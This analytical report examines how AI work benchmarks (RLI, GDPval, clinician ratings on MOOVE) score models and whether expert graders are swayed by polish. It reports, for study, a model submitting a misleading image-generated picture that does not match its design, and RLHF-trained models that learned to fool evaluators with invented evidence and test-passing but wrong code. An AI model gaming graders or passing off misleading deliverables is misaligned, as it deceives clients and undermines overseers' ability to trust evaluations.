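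An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and produces the finished work. Human evaluators compare it with the version a paid professional delivered and consider whether a client would pay for it. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who works on the index at Scale AI, said in an interview for *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) that nobody will pay for a beautiful window design if the dimensions are wrong. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

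The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the conditions for its mid-2026 tests. Agents had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticized each draft as a demanding client might, and the first agent then revised it. The later scores in the table come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

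| Model | Automation rate | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety, mid-2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety, mid-2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety, mid-2026 |

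The best score at launch in 2025 was 2.5%, so progress has been very fast. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% corresponds to 99 of the 240 projects. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are one project apart. Scale AI normally runs the human evaluations, but Anthropic doesn't name the graders in its table. Hinchcliffe (2026) also warns in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that a score of 41.3% on selected freelance projects doesn't mean AI can do 41.3% of jobs.

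### How GPT-5.5 scored both 84.9% and 6.3%

GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons but only 6.3% of its RLI projects. The RLI score, called the automation rate, is also a win-or-tie rate against a professional's deliverable, so its acceptance standard depends partly on how good each freelancer's work was. The gap between the two scores therefore can't come simply from one being relative and the other absolute.

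The most obvious difference is the tasks. Unlike GDPval's office work, RLI projects often require an agent to build a 3D model, edit a video or produce audio in specialist applications. The projects also take people longer, but length probably explains little of the gap. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time professionals needed increased. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, which compared early results from the two benchmarks, also attributes the gap to the content and context of the tasks.

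The results also depend on what graders are asked. A GDPval grader can prefer the model's report while thinking that neither report is ready to send. An RLI evaluator considers whether a client would accept the work, so one wrong dimension can lead the evaluator to reject a project that is otherwise better than the professional's. The size of this effect is unknown, but it would be easy to measure if GDPval's graders also said whether they would send each deliverable to a client without changes.

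The two benchmarks also have different baselines. RLI compares an agent's work with work that a freelancer sold, and GDPval compares a model's work with work that an experienced professional produced for the benchmark. It isn't clear which group did better work, but the choice of baseline can make a large difference, as it did when Zeinali and colleagues compared GLM 5.2 with experts who had used AI. Epoch grades work against what it expects of its staff instead of comparing it with a person's work.

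All these benchmarks may still overstate how well models could replace workers. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval and the RLI and concluded that their tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could do a whole job. An employee often has to work out what the client wants before there is a brief.

### One pass mark can't separate a near miss from a disaster

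A fixed standard doesn't automatically reveal severe errors, as Systems A and B from the earlier examples show. The human's work is again always worth 70, and only B produces disasters.

| Pass mark | Human | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| 70 | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| 80 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a pass mark of 70, A's dull memos and B's disasters both fail, so the two systems get the same score. A pass mark of 60 separates them because the dull memos pass and the disasters still fail. The failure rate at 60 is in effect a severe-failure rate, so a developer could publish results for two marks, a lower one for work that is safe to use and a higher one for work that is good enough to deliver.

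RLI projects include failures that differ in seriousness. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring far better than earlier models had, but the rounded prongs that hold the stone looked unprofessional, and a client wouldn't have accepted it as finished work. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a floor plan and a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. Its 3D model was crude and malformed, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A client could approve the bathroom based on a picture that doesn't match the design. The automation rate would count this misleading picture the same as the ring's clumsy prongs.

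Scale AI sorted the failures of the agents it tested in 2025 and found that 45.6% involved work below professional quality and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed deliverables. These categories describe what was wrong with the work, but not how much harm it could do. A client who received an unreadable file would know not to use it, while a wrong measurement in a convincing floor plan could do much more harm.

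The freelance platform Upwork has a more selective pass mark. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* describes Upwork's test of 322 jobs that human freelancers had completed to their clients' satisfaction. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 acceptance criteria for each job and sorted them into critical, important, optional and pitfall. A job that misses a critical criterion can't count as complete, which works like the veto rule in severity-based scoring. The share of jobs that missed a critical criterion would be close to a severe-failure rate if the experts reserved "critical" for errors that would cause serious harm. But a missing file format could also be critical to a client, so the label alone doesn't show that a failure was dangerous.

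### Who sets the standard, and would people meet it?

A pass mark depends heavily on who sets it. In Epoch's November test, two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as Epoch would expect of a contractor, but not as well as it would expect of an employee. An organisation that normally hires contractors for this work could reasonably call the result a success. Epoch is a research group with its own house style, so its standard for a chart or a short report may be stricter than most clients', or different. A hospital or law firm would need to set its own standard.

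A bigger problem is that Hong and colleagues' summary gives no average score for Epoch's own employees on the same tasks. If employees usually met every item, the best model's 82% would be a clear shortfall. If they typically met 85% on a first attempt, before a colleague's comments, the model would be nearly level with them. Researchers would also need the human rate of severe errors to know whether using the model adds risk.

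On the RLI, even a second professional would be unlikely to score 100%. If two equally good freelancers completed every project and evaluators called 20% of the comparisons ties, the second would have an automation rate of 60% against the first. Fable 5.2's 41.3% would be much closer to human performance than it appears. The 20% tie rate is hypothetical, but the Center for AI Safety could measure the real one by paying a second freelancer to do some of the projects.

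Applying an absolute standard consistently is also harder than ranking models. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the RLI and tuned its threshold to match human evaluators' results for four earlier models. On newer models, the judge put GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, nearly three times the evaluators' figure, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, more than twice theirs. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the evaluators, with a rank correlation of 0.90. An automated grader that works well for a leaderboard may therefore be unsafe for deciding whether work is acceptable.

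The Center for AI Safety says the scores were inflated because the deliverables are hard to inspect. To catch GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, a judge had to open the 3D project in the right application and look at the geometry. A judge that looked only at the picture would have had little reason to reject it.

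## Do expert graders reward polish and length over correctness?

A model's win rate can rise without its work becoming safer if attractive presentation misleads expert graders, as GPT-5.5's bathroom picture could mislead a client. Relying on the win rate assumes that graders notice dangerous errors and vote against work that contains them. That assumption fails if a grader misses the error, or sees it and prefers the work anyway.

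### Signs in GDPval's own results

In GDPval's first results, Claude Opus 4.1 led GPT-5 by about nine points, although GPT-5 was more accurate. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude stood out for aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for following instructions and calculating correctly. Of the four models whose losses they analysed, GPT-5 had the fewest instruction-following failures, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the fewest accuracy errors.

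Results also differed greatly by file format. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives these rates from a chart in the GDPval paper, without saying how they count ties:

| Format of the deliverable | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
| PDF | 46% | Not given |
| Excel | 45% | 36% |
| PowerPoint | 48% | Not given |
| Other | 50% | 49% |

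The Decoder speculates that layout and visual design sway the graders, and that models lose this advantage in plain text. But Patwardhan and colleagues note that the occupations and tasks that call for plain text tend to differ from those that call for other formats. Models may do badly on plain text because those tasks are harder for them.

Comparing the two models within a format mostly avoids this problem, because both did the same tasks. Claude was 8 points behind GPT-5 on plain text but 9 points ahead on Excel files. Graders who reward appearance would produce this pattern, but so would graders who correctly noticed that Claude built better spreadsheets. OpenAI's team ran Claude through Claude's own app to use a new feature for creating and analysing files, so Claude may have had better tools for making spreadsheets. The plain-text rates come from few tasks, since PDF, Excel and "other"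 files make up more than 80% of deliverables.

The table gives little evidence that graders simply reward length. A model can easily write more in plain text, yet both models did worst on plain text.

It is also unclear how much of the 5-point gain from a better prompt came from appearance. The prompt told GPT-5 to convert every page or slide to an image, look for cut-off text, overlaps and distortion, and treat every formatting error as a major issue. The model then inspected its work visually in 97% of runs, up from 15%. But the prompt also told it to check its deliverable against the instructions, and OpenAI's team at the same time let the model fetch web pages and had GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts. Any of these changes could have improved the content.

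### Confident wording and hidden errors

A better test is to change how something is written and see whether readers still find its errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) did this with crowdworkers. The researchers told AI models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers then marked factual errors, and the researchers checked 300 examples. Crowdworkers missed errors in general, but they missed more in assertive text. They also thought cautious text contained more factual errors than ordinary text, although the researchers found fewer.

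Asking about accuracy separately didn't solve the problem. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question, the crowdworkers correctly marked it as irrelevant but also marked it as less factual, even though such an answer can be entirely true. A bad first impression seems to have made them more likely to see errors. Graders rating severity could similarly judge a mistake more harshly in a messy report than in a neat one.

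Training can make this worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. Thirty-five evaluators from the freelance site Upwork had three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long passages. After one version of the training, they accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%, although the model was barely more accurate. It had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

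The same thing happened with programming. The evaluators were students who had ten minutes per program and usually checked it with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. The model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but still contained errors, and the share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

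These models were small and are now very old, and GDPval's graders spend more than an hour on a comparison. But the problem could affect any model trained on human approval. Such training corrects the errors people notice, so the remaining errors are increasingly ones people miss.

### Do professionals see the errors?

Several recent experiments suggest that experts miss a lot of flaws too, though they should catch more than crowdworkers. In Atlassian's *AI polish makes it harder to spot problems*, the software company's research team gave 903 office workers a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal deliberately left out a plan for getting employees to use the new help site, and it measured success by website traffic instead of by the number of requests. Some people received a rough draft and others a version that AI had polished. Those with the polished version were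 22% less likely to flag the first flaw and 15% less likely to flag the second.

People took 62% longer to review the polished version but read it only 31% more slowly, so it was probably also longer. The experiment therefore doesn't separate polish from length. The reviewers also weren't specialists in IT support. Managers and people over 45 found the flaws about equally often in both versions, which is encouraging for GDPval, whose graders are experienced. Adding an "Early Draft" label and a request for feedback nearly removed the effect across all reviewers. GDPval's graders see deliverables as finished work, but OpenAI could still warn them that any deliverable may contain a serious error.

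*EduPanel* (2026) measured how often experts noticed errors that researchers had planted in an AI judge's scores for teaching videos. The experts detected 29% of the scores that were wrong by two points, 41% of those wrong by three and 55% of those wrong by four. They caught larger errors more often, as defenders of the win rate would expect, but still missed nearly half of the largest ones.

Signs of reliability can also persuade experts to accept a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), an AI model's help raised 46 physicians' accuracy on medical questions from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model was wrong and none of its cited sources supported its answer, the physicians resisted the advice 92% of the time. When a source seemed to support the wrong answer, they resisted only 35% of the time. The physicians weren't being careless,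 since a supporting source is a better reason to trust an answer than a neat layout. Wrong answers with apparent support may also have been more plausible to begin with. But a grader who relies on citations instead of checking the answer could miss the same errors.

GDPval's graders have an advantage over the people in these three studies because they see two versions of the same work. If one care plan gives a dose of 5 mg and the other gives 50 mg, the grader has a reason to check. If only one contract has a liability clause, the grader can see that the other lacks it. This is probably the best reason to expect GDPval's graders to catch more errors than someone reviewing a single document.

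Even so, people who compare two answers sometimes choose the wrong one. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) analysed votes on questions with a definite answer. When one model was right and the other wrong, people chose the correct answer only 74% of the time. They made mistakes on complex formulas and on precise calculations, such as taxes and discount rates. These voters weren't selected for their expertise, and an accountant would probably do better on taxes. But an accountant also has to check the calculation to find the mistake, and a long spreadsheet contains many calculations.

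### Do they let the errors decide?

Even when experts notice a weakness, it may not change their overall verdict. Adams and colleagues tested this with 92 police supervisors, who averaged about 22 years of approving reports. The supervisors rated 80 police reports without knowing which ones officers had written with AI assistance. According to the ACLU, a US civil liberties group, 20 of the reports came from Draft One, an AI product that drafts reports from body-camera recordings.

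The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower on accuracy, enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. But their doubts about accuracy didn't change their decisions. They approved about 22% of both kinds of report, and their overall quality ratings showed no reliable difference. The AI-assisted reports used more complex language, but this didn't earn them higher ratings.

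Nobody planted errors in the reports, so the accuracy ratings reflect the supervisors' impressions. The supervisors also rated five other qualities, which increases the chance that at least one of the six would show a difference by luck. With 354 ratings in total, a real gap in approval of several points could have gone undetected.

The supervisors did no better than chance at guessing which reports involved AI, so the blinding worked. Blinding matters because knowing who did the work can affect how people treat its errors. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 Greek teachers saw student work with a deliberately wrong grade. When the grade was too harsh, they were less likely to correct it if they believed an AI had given it. Unlabelled comparisons avoid this problem as long as graders can't recognize the AI's style.

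Experts can also notice errors and reasonably decide that other qualities matter more. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged peer reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. AI reviewers raised more significant points than human reviewers, but were less often correct. The scientists still judged GPT-5.2's reviews to be at least as good as the best human reviewer's on 48.6% of papers. Their overall verdicts closely matched their ratings of individual points, so presentation probably didn't mislead them. The win-or-tie rate doesn't show that the AI reviewers' criticisms were wrong more often, which a journal editor would need to know.

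For many ordinary requests, graders see no difference in accuracy. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to compare 2,205 pairs of AI answers in seven languages. The annotators called a tie on truthfulness in 72.4% of comparisons but on overall quality in only 13.8%. In at least 58.6% of comparisons (72.4 − 13.8), they chose an overall winner without seeing any difference in truthfulness. Other qualities decided these votes, which is reasonable if both answers were equally truthful but a problem if the annotator missed a false statement.

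Elhassan and colleagues raise the same concern about clinicians, whose votes may also reflect fluency, formatting or a confident tone.

### Adjusting for length and style

Researchers can try to remove the influence of presentation from the votes statistically. The usual method adds a measure of length or style to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θA − θB + γz)))

Here θA and θB are the two models' strengths, z is the difference in length between their answers, and γ is how much that difference affects the vote. The strengths and γ are estimated from the same set of votes. If voters tend to choose the longer answer even when the same two models are competing, γ is positive, and the adjusted strengths exclude the benefit of length.

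Arena's style control does this for length and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. Its length-controlled version uses a similar equation, then sets the length difference to zero and recalculates the win rate.

Suppose a model beats another 60% of the time, its answers are typically one unit longer, and γ is 0.3. Its log-odds of winning are ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Subtracting 0.3 for the extra length leaves 0.11, or a win rate of about 53%. Length therefore accounts for about 7 of the model's 10 percentage points above 50%.

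*SciArena* (2025) applies this kind of regression to votes by researchers, who compare AI answers to questions about scientific literature. The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.039, so one extra unit would raise an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to about 51%. Citations that contradicted the answer had a coefficient of −0.154, so one extra unit would lower that chance to about 46%. The researchers evidently gave some weight to what the citations said as well as to how many there were.

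Length also seems to matter little in these votes. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) estimates that an answer was 1.2 points less likely to win for each standard deviation of extra length, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. This is some of the best evidence that experts don't simply reward length. But SciArena converts all answers to a standard format before anyone votes, so the result may not apply to slide decks and reports with very different layouts.

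Adjustment can also remove credit that a model deserves. A contract with a necessary liability clause is longer than one without it, and a care plan may need a table to make the doses clear. The regression can't separate the effect of the extra length on votes from the effect of what the extra text contained.

A more basic limit is that no adjustment can reveal an error that every grader missed. Let e be 1 if A's deliverable contains such an error and 0 if it doesn't. Because nobody noticed the error, the probability of a vote for A is the same in both cases:

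P(A beats B | z, e = 1) = P(A beats B | z, e = 0)

The votes then contain no information about e, however many of them researchers collect. Two models with equally long and well-formatted work would have the same adjusted score even if one regularly gave wrong doses.

If graders notice some errors but polish makes them harder to see, researchers could estimate the effect by adding two more terms. In comparisons where only A's work might contain an error, and z now measures how much more polished A's work is, the log-odds of A winning would be

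θA − θB + γz + βe + δze

A negative β would mean that errors reduce votes, and a positive δ would mean that they reduce votes less in polished work. Researchers need to know e to fit this equation, so someone must find the errors independently or plant them. Style control usually estimates only γ, the average benefit of polish across sound and flawed work.

### When AI models do the grading

AI judges have some of the same weaknesses. These judges have become more important as developers have moved from human votes to rankings such as GDPval-AA. Mikhailov and colleagues compared 12 AI judges with their human annotators. Ten favoured longer answers more often than the humans did. In nine of 12 pairings between a judge and a model from the same family, the judge also favoured that model's answers. The judges included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, so current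 judges may do better.

Asking graders to compare answers may itself increase the influence of style. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested AI judges on answers of equal quality, some of which were more assertive, wordy or flattering. These traits swayed the judges more when they compared two answers than when they scored each one separately, and the judges tended to avoid ties. A judge that has to pick a winner may rely on style when it sees no other difference. It is unclear whether human experts do this too, but the possibility is another reason to rate the severity of errors in each deliverable separately.

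AI judges can also reward vagueness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a case in which people preferred an answer with specific technical details, but models trained to predict human preferences chose a vaguer one that listed broad points. Severity penalties can already encourage hedging, and a judge with this bias would also reward it.

AI judges don't reliably match human taste either. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested them on 1,800 pairs of creative texts, selected to be similar in length and free of obvious factual or grammatical problems. General-purpose AI judges agreed with trained annotators' preferences only 53.9% of the time, barely better than chance. An automated win rate may therefore reward a different kind of polish from the kind clients want.

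Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. GDPval-AA's three judges can dilute one model's preference for its own family, but not a preference for length that all three share. Mikhailov and colleagues found that a majority vote of the five best judges was right 68.2% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the best single judge. On average, each of the five was right about 64% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent and each verdict had only two options, a majority would have been right about 74% of the time.

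Combining judges works better when each one lists the errors it finds than when they vote. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. An error that only one system noticed would usually not affect a majority vote, but it would still appear on a combined list. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which would also accumulate, so a person would need to check the list.

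All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This is worrying for professional work, because an omission such as a missing allergy warning leaves nothing on the page that looks wrong. An AI judge is more likely to notice the omission if it also sees a professional's version that includes the warning.

### When good presentation deserves credit

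Defenders of the win rate can reply that presentation is part of the job. The golf club in Hawaii specified branding and layout, so an ugly or unreadable procedure would not meet its request. The black squares in GPT-5's PDFs were real faults, and removing them improved the work. Good formatting can also make work safer, since a nurse is less likely to misread a dose in a clear table than in a crowded paragraph.

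This reply justifies giving sound work credit for good presentation, but not letting presentation hide a dangerous error. A simple example shows how much each effect could raise a flawed work's win rate. Suppose graders who notice a fatal flaw always vote against the work, while those who miss it choose the work 50% of the time when it is plain and 60% when it is polished. Suppose also that graders notice the flaw in plain work 60% of the time. If polish makes them 22% less likely to notice it, as it did for the first flaw in Atlassian's experiment, they notice it in polished work about 47% of the time.

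| Work | Graders who notice the flaw | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and plain | No flaw | 50% |
| Sound and polished | No flaw | 60% |
| Flawed and plain | 60% | 20% |
| Flawed and polished, if polish hides nothing | 60% | 24% |
| Flawed and polished, if polish hides the flaw from some graders | 47% | 32% |

Polish raises the flawed work's win rate by 12 points. About 4 of those points come from graders who missed the flaw for reasons unrelated to polish and liked the presentation. The other 8 come from graders who would have caught the flaw in a plainer version.

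Researchers could measure this by giving different graders four versions of the same deliverable: sound and plain, sound and polished, flawed and plain, and flawed and polished. In the example, the flaw cuts the plain version's win rate from 50% to 20%, which implies that 40% of graders missed it. Polish adds 10 points to sound work, so it should add 40% of that, or 4 points, to flawed work if graders still notice the flaw as often. A larger gain would suggest that polish led more graders to miss the flaw.

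## Do the systems that experts prefer make fewer severe errors?

A flawed deliverable can win a comparison partly because it is polished, but buyers choose between whole systems. If the systems that experts prefer also make fewer severe errors, buyers could use the win rate as a rough guide to safety, even though some individual votes are wrong. Testing this requires experts to compare deliverables and also score how dangerous each one is.

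The most direct evidence comes from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians assess AI models' answers to medical questions. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 blinded comparisons of answers from 13 models. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness (avoiding dangerous recommendations) and accuracy (being correct and following current guidelines). Elhassan and colleagues counted any score of −1 or below as a failure and concluded that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety.

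### The most preferred model had the most harmlessness failures

The table lists, in order of preference, the 12 models for which Elhassan's team gives full results. The preference scores are Bradley–Terry scores, and the failure rates are shares of clinicians' ratings. An ECG is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity.

| Rank | Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Read ECG images |
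|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | No |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | No |
| 3 | DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | No |
| 4 | GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | No |
| 5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | Yes |
| 6 | Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | Yes |
| 7 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | Yes |
| 8 | MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | No |
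| 9 | Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | Yes |
| 10 | Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | No |
| 11 | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | No |
| 12 | GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | Yes |

Clinicians would choose GPT-OSS 120B over Llama 3.3 70B about 79% of the time, according to the Bradley–Terry formula. But GPT-OSS failed on harmlessness more than twice as often, in 18.0% of ratings compared with 6.8% for Llama.

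Some other models show the opposite pattern, with higher preference accompanying fewer harmlessness failures. DeepSeek-Chat ranks third on preference and has the lowest failure rate, 5.0%, while GPT-4o ranks last and fails 15.7% of the time. In their conclusion, Elhassan and colleagues contrast GPT-OSS's 18.0% failure rate with 7.2% for "a more conservative model", Gemini 2.5 Flash, which ranks second on preference, behind GPT-OSS. The results show that the most preferred model can be one of the riskiest, but not that clinicians generally prefer riskier models.

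The accuracy figures for the two Llama models need particular caution. Llama 3.3 70B's average accuracy score is 1.67, with a 95% interval from 1.01 to 2.32, which extends beyond the top of the scale. Just three ratings, of 2, 2 and 1, would produce that average and interval. Its harmlessness interval is much narrower, so the 6.8% figure is probably based on far more ratings.

The EPFL team also has a stake in one of the models, because several of its members helped develop the Meditron medical models. *Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest versions. The results don't favor the Meditron model, though. It ranks tenth on preference and fails on harmlessness more than twice as often as the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B.

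### Two correlations that don't match

Across the 12 models, the correlation between preference rank and harmlessness failures is about 0.1. Rank 1 is the most preferred, so a positive correlation means less preferred models failed slightly more often. With so few models, a correlation this small is indistinguishable from zero.

A figure in the same paper gives a correlation between preference and failure rate of −0.61, or −0.64 when calculated from rank order. Elhassan and colleagues don't specify whether they measured preference by rank, where 1 is the most preferred, or by score. If they used rank, more preferred models tended to fail more often. If they used score, more preferred models tended to fail less often, which would contradict the paper's argument.

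The missing thirteenth model can't explain the difference. Adding it to the table would leave the rank-order correlation between about −0.16 and 0.27, whatever its preference rank and failure rate. The appendix doesn't explain the difference either.

The figure may come from an older version of the data. An earlier workshop paper by Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, used 18,685 comparisons, and the appendix of the later paper still mentions 18,748 case reviews. The main text also reports negative average harmlessness scores for some of the most preferred models, but all the averages in the table are positive.

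The pooled failure rates don't match the table either. Elhassan and colleagues report harmlessness failures in 22.0% of ratings for short cases and 36.9% for long ones, yet no listed model exceeds 18.0% overall. The thirteenth model could explain the gap only if it had a very high failure rate and a large share of the ratings. Until the team resolves these discrepancies, the −0.61 is not good evidence that clinicians prefer riskier models.

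### The models faced different cases

Even accurate failure rates could be misleading, because the models didn't all answer the same questions. Clinicians in different specialties chose models that suited their work, and only some models could read images. The five models that read ECGs all have accuracy failure rates above 26%, while none of the other seven exceeds 18.4%. Elhassan and colleagues warn against using the table to compare how dangerous the models are.

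Two equally safe models can have different failure rates if they handle different cases. Suppose each fails on 5% of written questions and 40% of ECGs. The first answers only written questions, so its failure rate is 5%. ECGs make up 30% of the second model's cases, so its failure rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40% = 15.5%. Clinicians who compared the models' answers to the same questions would have no safety reason to prefer either.

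A preference vote compares two answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty affects both models. A raw failure rate doesn't adjust for difficulty, so its correlation with preference could be close to zero even if clinicians always preferred the safer answer. Among the seven models that read no ECGs, the correlation is about −0.2, but seven models are too few to draw a conclusion. A fair test would give every model the same cases.

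### A score of −1 isn't necessarily severe

The failure rates also include problems less serious than severe errors. The scoring guide defines −2 as a severe failure that is dangerous or materially misleading, and −1 as notable issues that could mislead or omit key constraints. An answer that leaves out a relevant caveat could therefore count as a failure even if it is unlikely to injure anyone.

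Elhassan and colleagues don't give a separate rate for scores of −2, which would be closer to a severe-failure rate. Models could rank very differently on it. If a tenth of GPT-OSS's harmlessness failures and half of Llama 3.3 70B's were scores of −2, their severe-failure rates would be 1.8% and 3.4%, making Llama the more dangerous model.

The failure rates are also percentages of ratings, not of answers, so one clinician's −1 counts even if another clinician scored the same answer +1. GPT-OSS's 18.0% failure rate therefore can't be compared with the estimate that about 1.8% of GPT-5's GDPval deliverables were catastrophic.

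### Clinicians rarely voted against their own safety scores

The individual votes provide better evidence, because each one concerns two answers to the same case. For 5,168 comparisons, about a fifth of the total, Elhassan and colleagues had the clinician's vote and the same clinician's scores for both answers. For each criterion k, they calculated

Δₖ = score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer

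The safety contradiction rate is the share of votes in which Δₖ is below zero, meaning the clinician chose the answer they had scored as worse on that criterion. The safety non-informativeness rate is the share in which Δₖ is zero or below, meaning the chosen answer had no advantage on it. The difference between the two rates is the share of ties.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Scores tied | Chosen answer scored lower (contradiction rate) | Non-informativeness rate |
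|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 46.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 39.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% | 41.5% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% | 45.3% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasize the non-informativeness rates, and add that in 19.8% of votes the chosen answer had no advantage on any of these criteria. But the table also supports a more favorable reading, that clinicians almost always voted in line with the differences they saw. When the two harmlessness scores differed, clinicians chose the less harmful answer about 93% of the time (54.0/58.0). When the accuracy scores differed, they chose the more accurate answer about 97% of the time.

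When two answers tie on harmlessness, a clinician can still reasonably prefer one, such as the clearer of two answers that both score +2. A tie at −2 is much more worrying, because a dangerous answer then wins. Elhassan's team doesn't separate these cases or report how many wins went to potentially harmful answers.

The high agreement between votes and scores is also limited as evidence because the same clinician provided both. A dangerous error that the clinician missed would affect neither. A clinician who liked an answer might also have scored it more generously for safety, as Hosking and colleagues' experiments with crowdworkers suggest. The votes therefore show that clinicians acted on the safety differences they noticed, but they may have missed others.

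### Surface features and safety overlap

To see what else influenced the votes, Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict them from three groups of features. They measured each group's success with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the fitted model / log-likelihood of a model with no features)

This is 0 if the features don't help at all and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect.

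| Features | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Safety: accuracy and harmlessness scores | 0.551 |
| Surface: length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Behavior: refusing, or telling the user to seek care | 0.0002 |
| All features | 0.731 |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that surface features explain slightly more of the votes than safety does. Predicting votes from safety alone gives 0.551, and adding everything else raises this by only 0.180. Adding everything else to surface features raises the result by 0.143. Much of the information in each group is therefore also in the other, probably because careful answers tend to be accurate, clear and complete.

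Calling completeness a surface feature is also questionable, because an incomplete answer might omit a drug interaction that could kill the patient. Of the three surface features, only length is clearly separate from medical quality, and the team doesn't report how well length alone predicts votes. Winning answers tended to be longer, but voters may have preferred the length, the useful detail, or both.

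More troubling, models' preference scores are almost unrelated to their accuracy among long answers, with a rank correlation of 0.01 compared with 0.62 among short answers. Long answers also have harmlessness failures in 49.7% of ratings, compared with 22.6% for short ones. Clinicians may find it harder to weigh errors in long answers, which would be a concern for expert preferences on GDPval's much longer deliverables. But long answers may also respond to harder cases, and the failure rates, like the other pooled rates, don't fit the individual models' results.

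### Failures concentrate in a few specialties

The overall preference ranking can hide specialties in which models give dangerous responses more often. Elhassan and colleagues count a response as dangerous if it fails on either harmlessness or accuracy, and found that the rate of such responses varied widely across specialties.

| Specialty | Responses | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Dangerous by either criterion |
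|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG reading | 1,226 | 24.4% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| Pathology | 1,360 | 31.2% | 36.2% | 38.2% |
| Reproductive health | 2,084 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Endocrinology | 218 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| General surgery | 41 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The 89.9% failure rate for ECG reading is alarming, but calling the failures "dangerous" overstates what clinicians found, because nearly two-thirds of the ECG responses failed on accuracy without failing on harmlessness. These older models' individual ECG failure rates are also high, but they range from 34.8% to 53.3%, and no average of them could reach 89.9%. The two sets of figures must therefore use different data or count failures differently.

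The low failure rates also need careful interpretation. General surgery had no failures in 41 responses, but its true rate could still be several percent. Endocrinology questions averaged only 15.5 words and none exceeded 57, whereas every intensive-care question was longer than 57 words. Part of the difference between specialties may therefore come from question difficulty.

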